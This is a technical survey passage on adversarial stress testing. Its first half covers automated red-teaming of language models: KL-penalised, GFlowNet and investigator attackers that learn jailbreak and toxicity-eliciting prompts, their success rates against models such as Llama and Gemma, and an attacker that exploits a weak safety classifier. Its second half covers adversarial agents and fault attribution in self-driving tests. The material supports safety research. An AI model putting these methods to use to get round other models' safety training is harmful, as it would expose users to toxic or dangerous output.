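The KL penalty averages over what the attacker writes, so it is a poor measure of what the attacker leaves out. An attacker that wrote only the common prompt in the example would have a divergence of just log(1/0.9), about 0.1. This helps explain why the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 kept returning to the word "invisible" despite a KL penalty.

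*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a test of methods for drawing rare outputs from a language model, measures the divergence in both directions. It uses the direction in the attacker's penalty to measure realism, and the opposite direction, which averages over the true distribution, to measure coverage. The usual penalty alone gives an attacker a direct incentive for realism but a much weaker one for coverage.

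Averaging also keeps the penalty for occasional nonsense small. An attacker that copies the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise writes one string of gibberish, to which the reference model gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, has a divergence of only about 0.94, compared with 100 for an attacker that writes the gibberish every time. Theoretical work, including *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), has also examined how far such a penalty can hold an agent to trusted behaviour.

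### Attackers that repeat themselves

Perez and colleagues suggested increasing β to make an attacker's prompts more varied. Hong and colleagues found that this works but makes the attacks much less effective. A heavier penalty forces the attacker to imitate the reference model, which may be bad at attacking. In the top row of the table above, the attacker likewise stays close to normal behaviour and does almost no harm.

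Hong and colleagues therefore kept the KL penalty and added two kinds of reward. One is a bonus for entropy, with weight λ. On its own, this changes the best attacker to

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; e^{R(x)/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

The reference probability is now raised to a power below 1. If λ equals β, the power is a half, and a prompt a million times rarer than another counts as only a thousand times rarer. The bonus encourages variety by weakening the reference model's influence. Since most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, this weakening may partly explain why the attacker also needed the gibberish detector described earlier.

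The other kind of reward encourages novelty by scoring each new prompt higher the less it resembles earlier ones in wording and meaning. In a test where the attacker added a few words to film reviews and GPT-2 continued them, the attacker drew about as many toxic replies as earlier methods, with more varied prompts. Against models trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies than those methods and its prompts were again more varied.

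Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, changed the training method instead. They used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. Their reward is

$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y[\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x,y)]\Big)\cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

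where y is the target's reply and p_toxic is the probability of toxicity according to a classifier. They set β to 0.1 and γ to 1. A prompt's reward is then roughly the tenth power of its toxicity score times its probability under the reference model. This is the formula for π\* again, with log p_toxic as the disruption reward. In principle, then, a GFlowNet has the same goal as an attacker trained on that reward with a KL penalty.

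In practice the methods ended up in very different places. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and then tried the same prompts on other models. This table gives the share of prompts that drew toxic replies:

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it (training target) | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
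| Entropy and novelty rewards added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet with retraining | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

The basic attacker had collapsed to producing almost only one prompt, which worked on Gemma and Mistral but failed on the nine other models tested. With β above zero, the best attacker in theory spreads its probability over more than one prompt, unless the reference model gives probability to only one. But the formula describes the result of ideal training, and ordinary reinforcement learning can get stuck well before reaching it.

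The second row shows results for the method of Hong and colleagues, who reported drawing toxic replies from a safety-trained version of Llama 2. Lee, Kim and colleagues got none from the safety-trained model they tested. The two groups used different classifiers for safety-trained models, which may explain part of the difference.

The GFlowNet alone did poorly against models with safety training, probably because too few of its attacks succeeded for it to learn from. Retraining mostly fixed this problem. The researchers kept the first-stage prompts that exceeded thresholds for both toxicity and reference probability, then trained a fresh copy of the original attacker to imitate them all equally. This took under two hours, compared with more than a day and a half for the first stage when the target was Llama-2-7b-chat. Retraining also discarded the proportions that the GFlowNet was built to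 learn, because a prompt that barely passed the thresholds now counted as much as a far more probable one.

A reference model does not stop an attacker from exploiting errors in the disruption reward. For targets with safety training, Lee, Kim and colleagues normally took toxicity scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. When they switched to a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, the attacker learned to write requests for violence, often against groups with made-up names. The target refused them, but in four published examples the RoBERTa classifier still gave scores between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard gave at most 0.02. The RoBERTa classifier read the prompt along with the reply, so it was probably reacting to the hostile prompt. The prompts were grammatical, so requiring fluency would not have prevented them.

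### Working backwards from a reply

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues start from the reply they want and train an attacker, which they call an investigator, to write a prompt that produces it. For a wanted reply y, the investigator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log p(y \mid x)] + \beta_1 H(\pi) + \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log p(x)]$$

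Here p is the target model. The first term rewards prompts that make the reply probable, the second rewards variety, and the third rewards fluency. If both weights are 1, the best investigator draws from p(x | y), the distribution of prompts that would precede the reply y if the target had written both prompt and reply.

The two weights need not be equal. In one experiment Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, so the best investigator uses p(x) to the power of one sixth. This constrains fluency only weakly, since a prompt a million times less probable than another counts as only ten times less probable. They also started from a pretrained language model, and they observe that this alone steers the investigator towards fluent text.

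The investigator is trained by direct preference optimisation. In each round it writes several prompts for the same reply, and training shifts probability towards whichever prompt in a pair makes the reply more likely. The method includes a KL penalty, but as the algorithm is described, the reference model in each round is the current investigator. The penalty therefore limits how far the investigator moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If every round reached its optimum, ten rounds with a β of 1 would give the same attacker as one round with a β of 0.1. In the three-prompt example, that would raise the rare prompt's share from 0.3% to 59%.

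Some of these investigators learned mainly to tell the target to repeat the wanted reply. Such prompts are fluent and effective but reveal little. Li and colleagues then ran further rounds that penalised prompts the earlier investigators were likely to write. These rounds produced other strategies, such as opening with a list of topics that leads naturally into the reply. In a test on ordinary web text, entropy rose from 0.40 for the first investigator to 1.43 for the combined set. The average log-probability of the wanted reply fell from −0.92 to −1.15, but the best of several attempts improved from −0.62 to −0.53.

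For each of the 50 harmful requests in a standard set, at least one of 25 prompts succeeded against Llama-3.1 8B, the model used in training. The same approach drew out 85% of a set of common misconceptions.

Some of these results depended heavily on the data used to train the investigator's starting point. Li and colleagues first used WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, then repeated the work with UltraChat, a synthetic collection. Success against Llama-3.1 8B stayed at 100%, but when they tried the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success fell from 26% to zero. They had suspected that WildChat contains attacks written by people. If so, some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) will count as fairly normal behaviour under a model fitted to real users' messages.

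### Fluent prompts and likely prompts

A prompt can be good English and still be something that nobody would type. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, make this distinction and apply adaptive stress testing to text. Some invented prompts show the difference:

| Prompt | Fluent? | Likely from a user? |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a shirt? | Yes | Yes |
| wine stian shirt how remove | No | Yes |
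| Which wine would a shirt order if shirts could drink? | Yes | Hardly ever |
| shirt order the which if wine drink | No | No |

A filter for gibberish would probably reject the second prompt and accept the third, although the second is the more realistic test. Likelihood also depends on context, so the third prompt would be unremarkable halfway through a conversation of surreal riddles.

One of Li and colleagues' investigators drew misconceptions out of the target. It asked about the sights and sounds that matadors use, and the target suggested that the colour of the cape provokes the bull. A curious tourist might well ask the same question. To get the target to agree that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of somebody who had just been bitten. This prompt is equally fluent, but few people would send it outside of fiction and games.

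Hardy and colleagues reward the attacker with

$$\alpha\,U(s') + \zeta\,U(a,s') + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{\text{length}(a)}$$

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the attacker's addition, s′ is the target's continuation, and U is a safety classifier's estimate that the text is unsafe. The last term is the average log-probability per token under the target. The conversations start from harmless Reddit posts. The targets are models without the usual chatbot training, which continue whatever text they receive.

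The results below, against Llama-3.1 8B, come from a single training run. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p per token, so lower values mean more probable text.

| Source of the attacking text | Log-perplexity | Unsafe continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Model trained on a collection of toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| The same model with no extra training | 3.07 | 2.6% |
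| AdvPrompter, an earlier attacker | 4.42 | 5.7% |
| Attacks written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% |

Hardy and colleagues summarise this as an attack success rate 5.1 times higher, with text 2.1 times more likely. Judging by the table, these ratios seem to come from different comparisons. The 5.1 is close to the ratio between ASTPrompter's success rate and that of the model trained on toxic prompts (39.0 to 7.4, or 5.3), whose text was slightly more probable than ASTPrompter's. The 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter. ASTPrompter still beats AdvPrompter on both measures, with nearly seven times the success rate.

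The likelihood ratio also applies to each token, so it compounds over a whole prompt. Over 20 tokens, the perplexity gap of 0.6 between Hardy and colleagues' attacker and the untrained model makes the attacker's text about 160,000 times less probable, although they describe its perplexity as almost unchanged.

Scoring whole prompts by their probability favours short ones, because a prompt's probability falls with each added word. Lee, Kim and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that their classifier rated as almost certain to succeed. The shortest had a log-probability of −26 and the others −83 and −88. Under their reward, the shortest would appear more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. Dividing the log-probability by length removes this bias, but then one absurd word may barely lower the score of a long and otherwise ordinary prompt.

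People wrote the prompts in the last row of the table, yet the target assigned them lower probability than text from the untrained model. This may be partly because people trying to provoke a chatbot write unusual things. But people in general don't write whatever is most predictable to a language model, so an attacker rewarded for predictability may end up sounding like a language model.

### What each reference model represents

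Being close to a reference model makes an attack realistic only if that model resembles the people who will use the target. KL penalties remain in use: Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, tie their attacker to its own starting point, an ordinary chatbot that they have instructed to write jailbreaks. The reference models in this section differ a good deal:

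| Attacker | Reference model | What it treats as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-2, continuing the text it receives | General web text |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues | GPT-2 after training on 3,003 toxic prompts | Prompts that researchers collected as attacks |
| Hardy and colleagues | The target | Whatever the target would write next |
| Li and colleagues | In theory the target, in training the investigator itself | Text that could lead to the wanted reply |
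| Burzyński and colleagues | The attacker before training | A chatbot's idea of a jailbreak |

These reference models can keep prompts readable, and most were probably chosen for that, but none of them models what ordinary users ask. The target is a reasonable reference model when it continues its own text, as in Hardy and colleagues' set-up. For a chatbot, the probability that a user would type the prompt is more useful.

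### Rare replies and the propensity bound

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wanted to find ordinary-looking prompts that bring out very rare behaviour. An attacker searching for such prompts can train for a long time without a single success, so it has no reward to learn from. The lab's report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* introduced the propensity bound to deal with this. As Burzyński and colleagues explain, the method samples replies from a modified target that misbehaves readily, then adjusts the reward for how probable those replies are under the real target.

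Let p be the real target, q the modified one, and S(x, y) a score for how fully reply y shows the behaviour. A bound of this kind follows from the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[S(x,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\log S(x,y) + \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The left side is the quantity the tester wants, and the right side needs only samples from q. A prompt that works only on the modified target scores badly because p(y | x) is then tiny.

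Suppose the real target misbehaves once in a million replies, spread evenly over a thousand different wordings. If the modified target produces those wordings equally often, every ratio is 10⁻⁹/10⁻³, and the bound gives exactly one in a million. If it always uses just one of them, the ratio is 10⁻⁹, and the bound is a thousand times too low. When q produces only the bad behaviour, the gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to the real target's distribution of bad replies. Xun and colleagues use this divergence to measure realism.

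Results from Xun and colleagues suggest that a good q is hard to build. They drew a billion replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to obtain true samples of behaviours with probabilities from one in ten to one in 100,000. They then measured how little computation other methods needed to imitate those samples. On one example task, training on true samples took 3.7 million model runs and reached a realism divergence of 4.3, so its outputs were typically about 70 times as frequent as they should have been. Choosing a good instruction took 19,000 runs and reached 25.2, a factor of about 90 billion. Across the benchmark, no earlier training method, GFlowNets included, clearly beat plain training on true samples.

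The propensity bound can be useful without being tight, since an attacker only needs it to rank prompts roughly. Burzyński and colleagues used the bound to train one attacker on eight prohibited requests at once. On 39 new requests, it succeeded in 60% of attempts against a Google model, compared with 7% for an attacker trained directly on the target. When they trained separate attackers for single, harder requests, the bound led to almost no successes, and many of those attackers kept refusing to write attacks. In a follow-up on one request, they removed the refusals first, but only one of three runs produced successes.

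Transluce reports, in a summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page *3b1b Talent*, that its attackers found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour that the lab has since found using automated methods.

The bound applies to the probability of the reply given the prompt, not to the probability of the prompt itself. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann acknowledges that these methods don't show how likely the situations are in the real world. Schwettmann proposes measuring behaviour on real user data where it is available, and otherwise building realistic simulations of users. A simulated user could also serve as the reference model for an attacker.

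### Human drivers as the reference model

In driving, engineers can build a reference model by imitation learning. They train a network π_human on recordings of human drivers to predict the next action a from the current situation s. At every step, the attacker then receives a naturalness reward, either log π_human(a | s) or the full KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of −log(P/q) over episodes that the attacker produces, where P/q is the same likelihood ratio used in importance sampling.

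Because a drive has many steps, the best attacker has to take the future into account:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)\; e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Q(s, a) is the total reward the attacker can expect after taking action a in state s, minus future penalties. The attacker can therefore take an action that looks harmless much more often if it sets up a collision later.

The quality of the human model matters at least as much as β. Imagine that the target has stopped at a red light and the attacker, in the next lane, can hit it by steering towards it for five steps in a row. A collision earns 1 point and β is 0.1. These three models of human driving, with made-up numbers, lead to very different attackers:

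| Human model | Probability of all five steps | How often the best attacker does it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the stopped car and gives each step a probability of 0.3 | 0.0024 | 98% |
| Gives the first step 0.001, then 0.9 for each later step, as with a distracted driver | 0.00066 | 94% |
| Gives each step 0.001, whatever came before | 10⁻¹⁵ | About once in 45 billion attempts |

The first model has the same flaw as the bell curve at the crosswalk. The third treats the steps as independent, so it almost entirely rules out a distracted driver. The second is the most believable, but with this β it still allows the attack nearly every time. A tester who considers 94% too high can raise β. At 0.2, for example, the best attacker would swerve in about 9% of episodes.

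Some imitation methods use a classifier instead of explicit probabilities. The classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from a human rather than the attacker. With equal numbers of examples from each, an ideal classifier gives log(D/(1 − D)) = log(π_human/π). Averaged over the attacker's actions, this equals minus the KL divergence. The equality holds only while engineers keep retraining the classifier on the attacker's latest driving. Once they freeze it, the attacker can move towards unnatural driving that the classifier has never seen.

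Both approaches depend on recordings, which contain very few crashes. If an action never occurs in a million comparable situations, the data show only that its probability is likely below about three in a million. Any lower estimate is the network's extrapolation. An attacker spends much of its time in situations that are rare in the recordings, so it depends heavily on the naturalness reward where that reward is least reliable.

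*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer et al., 2024) sets a stricter requirement that the attack leave the statistics of the target's observations unchanged. A KL penalty on the attacker's actions only discourages departures from normal behaviour, so it can leave differences that the target could detect.

Recordings of real traffic include drivers who tailgate, cut in and run red lights. An attacker can copy the worst of these drivers, earn a high naturalness reward, and cause collisions that are clearly its own fault.

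## Penalising attackers that are themselves to blame

Engineers can discourage such attacks with a safety-guided penalty, which reduces the attacker's reward when it hits a third party, leaves the road, swerves or brakes abruptly, or breaks a traffic rule. If the penalties outweigh the reward for a collision, the attacker gains nothing by ramming the target and has to create a situation in which the target makes the mistake.

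Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave each attacking car an aim of its own, such as reaching its destination quickly. The car's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{personal}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{adversarial}}$$

where the adversarial part pays for the target's failure. A car that rams the target loses its personal reward, so it has a reason to drive normally. How strong that reason is depends on α. If arriving is worth 1 point and the target's failure is worth 5, the attacker still gains by giving up its journey.

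An attacker's failure to finish its journey is also a poor measure of fault. An attacker could cut in so sharply that the target swerves into a third car, then arrive on time and collect the rewards for both the crash and the journey. To penalise that, the reward must include a definition of fault.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The usual starting point is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care, and expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

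For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at a_max,brake, the hardest braking expected of it under the rules. The rear car accelerates at a_max,accel until it responds, and then brakes at a_min,brake, the gentlest braking the rules allow.

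Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres. The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' total distances, about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

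The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. It would be 65 metres if the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking values, because overly cautious assumptions would make normal traffic impossible.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short, and from that moment each road user must make a "proper response". A car that has come too close to the one ahead must brake at a_min,brake or harder once its response time is over. Two cars that have drifted too close side by side must stop moving towards each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision can happen if everyone responds properly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that a proper response should prevent collisions whatever other vehicles do, within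 a prescribed range of behaviour. So if a collision happens, at least one party must have broken the rules, and a program can work out which by checking each time step.

Under these rules, the pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is to blame, because the stationary car has already done what they require.

### Paying only for the car's mistakes

Corso and colleagues built RSS into the reward for adaptive stress testing. They objected that the original reward led to crashes the car could not avoid and to the same kind of crash again and again.

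Their answer to the first complaint uses f_imp, the fraction of time steps at which the car's response was improper. A collision counts as a failure only if f_imp exceeds a threshold, f_crit:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car has collided and } f_{\text{imp}} > f_{\text{crit}} \\ -\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}} & \text{if time runs out with no such failure} \\ -M(a \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

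The last line is the usual penalty for improbable actions. Because α is large, a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car now does no better than one who never touches it. The β term replaces the distance between pedestrian and car and is meant to guide the attacker towards failures. As printed, though, it subtracts more reward the worse the car behaves. Corso and colleagues say they treat improper driving as a sign that a collision is more likely, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

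They trained one attacker with the original reward and another with the new one, on a crosswalk with one pedestrian, and drew 1,000 action sequences from each. In the original attacker's collisions, the car was usually not at fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. In the new attacker's collisions, the car always behaved improperly at some point, and in most of them it did so for more than 25% of the time steps.

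The attacker clearly learned to earn the new reward. It is harder to tell whether the failures it finds are more useful, because f_imp was both the training signal and the measure of success. In the example that Corso and colleagues publish, the car fails to stop for the pedestrian because of noise in its sensor readings, and the attacker sets that noise. A car that can't locate a pedestrian will break the RSS rules however good its driving software is, so confusing the sensors may be the easiest way to make the car appear at fault. Only the penalty for improbable noise discourages the attacker from doing this.

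The parameters also affect who is blamed. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, since their simulated car reacts without delay, and set both braking limits to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. These values make the safe distance between two cars at the same speed zero, so one could follow the other bumper to bumper without breaking the rule. They warn that industrial users should choose the parameters carefully.

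For the second complaint, Corso and colleagues tried a separate reward, which is higher the further a failure's paths lie from those of earlier failures. They tested it on the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, in which pedestrians had caused all 25 failures under the original reward. Under the new reward, pedestrians caused 15. In 4 others the leading car braked too little for someone on the crosswalk, and in 6 the second car followed the first too closely. These ten failures point to the cars' software, even though the reward doesn't measure fault. The researchers left combining the two rewards to future work.

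### Grades, penalties and limits

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, grade each crash by who was mainly to blame and whether that driver tried to prevent it by braking hard or abandoning a lane change. The target drives on a simulated three-lane highway. The attacker also earns the reward if the target hits some other car.

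| Driver mainly to blame | Tried to prevent the crash? | Attacker's reward | Reward if both cars were changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | No | 1 | 0.8 |
| Target | Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another car | Yes | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Another car | No | −1 | −0.8 |

In a million episodes with ten cars on the road and no attacker, the target caused 51 crashes and tried to avoid all of them. With the attacker present, it caused 1,172 and made no attempt to avoid 821 of them. But the other car was to blame in another 657 crashes, and in all but one of these that car was the attacker. The published counts leave out crashes in which the other car was to blame and made no effort to avoid the crash, so the attacker's true share of the blame may be higher.

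The reward may explain this. The attacker loses only 0.5 for a crash that is its own fault if it brakes or turns back at the last moment, but it loses 1 for letting the target drive out of range. When the target is about to get away, the attacker therefore scores better by hitting it.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a coarser scale. The attacker earns 1 point if only the target collides, earns 0.5 if both do, and loses 1 if only the attacker does. The scale doesn't account for blame, so an attacker that rams the target still earns half a point.

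*Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) penalises aggressive driving directly. The attackers earn 10 points when the target collides with anything. An attacker loses 10.5 points whenever it changes lane, or accelerates or brakes beyond a set limit, so a single aggressive act more than cancels the reward for a collision. A small extra reward for distance speeds up training.

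Liu and colleagues tested four driving policies on a highway, at a merge and at a roundabout. Against a policy trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, three attackers working together caused a collision in 4% of episodes on the highway, 4% at the merge and 11% at the roundabout. Against a planning method designed for extra safety, the figures were 85%, 90% and 27%. They count all of these collisions as the target's fault, but the reward doesn't take the target's actions into account. Their evidence of fault is a set of example scenes. In one, two attackers drive ahead of the target and beside it, and the target crashes while trying to overtake between them. It could have slowed down instead, so blaming it seems fair. The success rates don't show how many of the other collisions were also the target's fault.

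In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden determined who would be at fault mostly through their choice of driving scenario. The target follows the attacker on a straight road and the attacker cannot steer, so if the target runs into the attacker, the target is normally to blame. Hard limits keep the attacker's acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s² and its speed within a range such as 17 to 30 m/s. At each step, the attacker's reward is 1 divided by the time gap between the cars in seconds, capped at 100.

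The attacker targeted two neural networks, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Neither had collided in ten hours of manually designed tests, and the imitation network had looked safer because its smallest time gap was 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the reinforcement learning network. Over 50,000 episodes against each, the attacker caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the reinforcement learning network. All 16 happened when the leading car could go up to 35 m/s, faster than anything in the networks' training.

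The attacks exposed a flaw in the imitation network, which sped up to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking. One attacker exploited this by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down until the target came rushing up behind, then braking as hard as the limits allowed. The limits applied only to single actions, so they allowed this pattern even though few people drive like that for minutes on end.

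*Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) turns such limits into a general scheme. Engineers write the attacker's rules in formal logic and rank them by importance, an idea the researchers took from RSS. The attacker earns a reward for disruption only in episodes where it keeps every rule. Otherwise it receives a penalty that grows with the importance of the highest-ranked rule it broke, so keeping several minor rules doesn't offset breaking an important one.

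These designs place their conditions on different parties:

| Design | What the attacker must do | What the target must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Corso and colleagues | Avoid improbable actions | Collided after enough improper steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Avoid being mainly to blame | Collided, and been mainly to blame |
| Liu and colleagues | Avoid lane changes and hard acceleration or braking | Collided |
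| Kuutti and colleagues | Stay within limits on speed and acceleration | Come close to the car ahead |
| Qin and colleagues | Keep every rule on the list | Broken its own specification |

### When both drivers are wrong

If two cars move into the middle lane at the same moment, one from the left lane and one from the right, RSS requires both to stop moving sideways. If neither does, both are at fault. Zhang and colleagues follow Chinese traffic law, under which the car from the left should give way, and they reduce the reward slightly because the blame is shared. In a country with a different rule, the attacker could lose reward for the same crash.

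Corso and colleagues assess fault by the car's conduct alone, so their reward does not account for shared fault. If a pedestrian sprints into the road in front of a car and the car brakes slightly too gently, the pedestrian could receive the full reward, minus the penalty for improbable movements. Liu and colleagues' reward has the reverse problem, because an attacker that changes lane loses 10.5 points even if the target was speeding and had plenty of room to slow down.

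*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that delays can make blame start at different times for the two cars. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises RSS for assigning responsibility badly when a vehicle benefits other road users by departing from its proper response.

Several attackers can together make the target crash even when each behaves well. At the merge in Liu and colleagues' tests, one attacker stays ahead of the target while another times its entry from the side. The target changes lane to avoid them and hits a third car. None of the attackers drives aggressively, although the combination would be rare in ordinary traffic. *KG-ASG* (2026) warns that many methods don't distinguish the vehicle responsible for the final conflict from those that only block the way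 or apply pressure, which may inflate reported success rates. Wachi's partial remedy is to rerun the episode with one attacker at a time, then with pairs, to see which of them can make the target fail. This identifies the attackers that contributed, but they may not have done anything wrong.

### A legal but reckless cut-in

In another case, the two cars are again travelling at 20 metres per second, but the attacker is in the next lane. It signals, moves in 25 metres ahead of the target and then brakes hard. It may not have broken any specific traffic law, but under RSS it is to blame, because 25 metres is less than the safe distance of 40 and the attacker's sideways movement made the situation dangerous. If it had moved in at 45 metres and then braked at 8 m/s², the target would have been responsible for stopping in time.

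With the parameters that Corso and colleagues chose, the same cut-in would be acceptable at 25 metres, and even at 5.

Zhang and colleagues judge fault from the positions of the cars one time step (one second) before the crash. If the attacker is fully in the target's lane by then, they treat the crash as an ordinary rear-end collision and blame the target. An attacker could therefore cut in recklessly, wait a second or two, then brake and still be rewarded. They acknowledge that they check only one moment before the crash, and that the full RSS model would need a longer memory. *Dynasto* (2026) addresses this by penalising the attacker if the cars were closer than the safe distance when it began its unsafe manoeuvre.

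Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising every lane change, reckless or not. This gives their attackers little reason to cut in, so the tests show little about how the target handles cut-ins, which any car on a highway has to face.

### Defending against drivers who break the rules

A good driver also makes allowances for other people's mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. A driver approaching on green must brake if there is enough room to stop. The driver must also stop for a pedestrian who crosses against the light, provided the pedestrian steps out while the car is still at a safe distance. If the pedestrian steps out later and the car hits them, the driver is not responsible.

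The fifth rule of RSS also requires the car to take evasive action when another driver fails to respond properly, if it has a manoeuvre that would prevent the collision. The car may assume that the other driver will carry on as before, and the manoeuvre must not break the car's obligations to anyone else. Under the full model, the target can therefore be at fault for not taking evasive action, even if the attacker broke the rules first.

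Corso and colleagues used only the basic rules on lengthways and sideways distance. Their version excuses the car when a pedestrian walks into its side, as long as the car isn't moving sideways, even if braking earlier would have prevented the collision. An attacker that gets no reward for such collisions has no incentive to find the ones the car could have avoided.

A serious objection to this approach is that a self-driving car will meet people every day who speed, run red lights and step into the road without looking. If the reward excludes every attack in which the attacker is to blame, the tests can't show how the car copes with these people. A car could pass every test and still be involved in crashes that a more alert driver would have prevented.

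Strict rules can also hide the target's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues say that Wachi's personal reward restricts the attackers so much that it rules out many crashes for which the target is responsible. Their own penalty on lane changes seems open to the same criticism.

Liu and colleagues defend excluding these attacks with the common argument that training on such crashes makes a car too cautious, but that is a weak reason to leave them out of a test.

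Another approach is to keep at-fault attacks but rank them low. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) gives the highest reward to collisions that are the target's fault, less to near misses, and less still to collisions that are someone else's fault. This favours attacks that provoke the target's mistakes, but a crash the attacker causes can still earn some reward.

The most direct reply to the objection is to judge the target against a careful driver in the same situation, whoever broke the rules first. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay each crash with the attacker's path unchanged and a model of a careful and competent driver controlling the target's speed. If the careful driver avoids the collision, they judge the target at fault. By this test, the target was at fault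 in 88.7% of their attacker's collisions, compared with 7% to 45% for three earlier methods. (The 45% is based on only about 29 collisions.) Their published reward function encourages the attacker to approach and hit the target but has no term for fault, so the high share must come from other parts of the method, such as the choice of attacking vehicle and the model of normal driving it starts from.

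Whether the target is at fault still depends on which model of a careful driver the tester uses. Xiao and colleagues used three models, including one based on RSS, and the share of collisions attributed to the target ranged from 80% to 97% across them. The target was at fault under all three models in 74% of cases and under none in 2%. The modelled drivers can brake but not steer, so the models are least reliable at roundabouts, where the target was at fault in only 57.5% of collisions under the main model.

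## Keeping the failure avoidable for the target

Xiao and colleagues' test blames the target for any crash that a careful driver would have avoided. It is useful to keep fault and avoidability apart. A failure is avoidable if some possible policy of the target would have prevented it. Fault depends on a set of rules, and probability depends on how people usually behave. All eight combinations can occur:

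| Avoidable? | Who is to blame? | How common? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Target | Common | The car ahead brakes for a queue, and the target brakes too late despite a safe gap. |
| Yes | Target | Rare | The car ahead stops for a loose horse, and the target brakes too late despite a safe gap. |
| Yes | Attacker | Common | A driver cuts in too closely, and the target has room to brake but doesn't. |
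| Yes | Attacker | Rare | A car comes the wrong way down a motorway in plain view, and the target stays in its lane although the next one is empty. |
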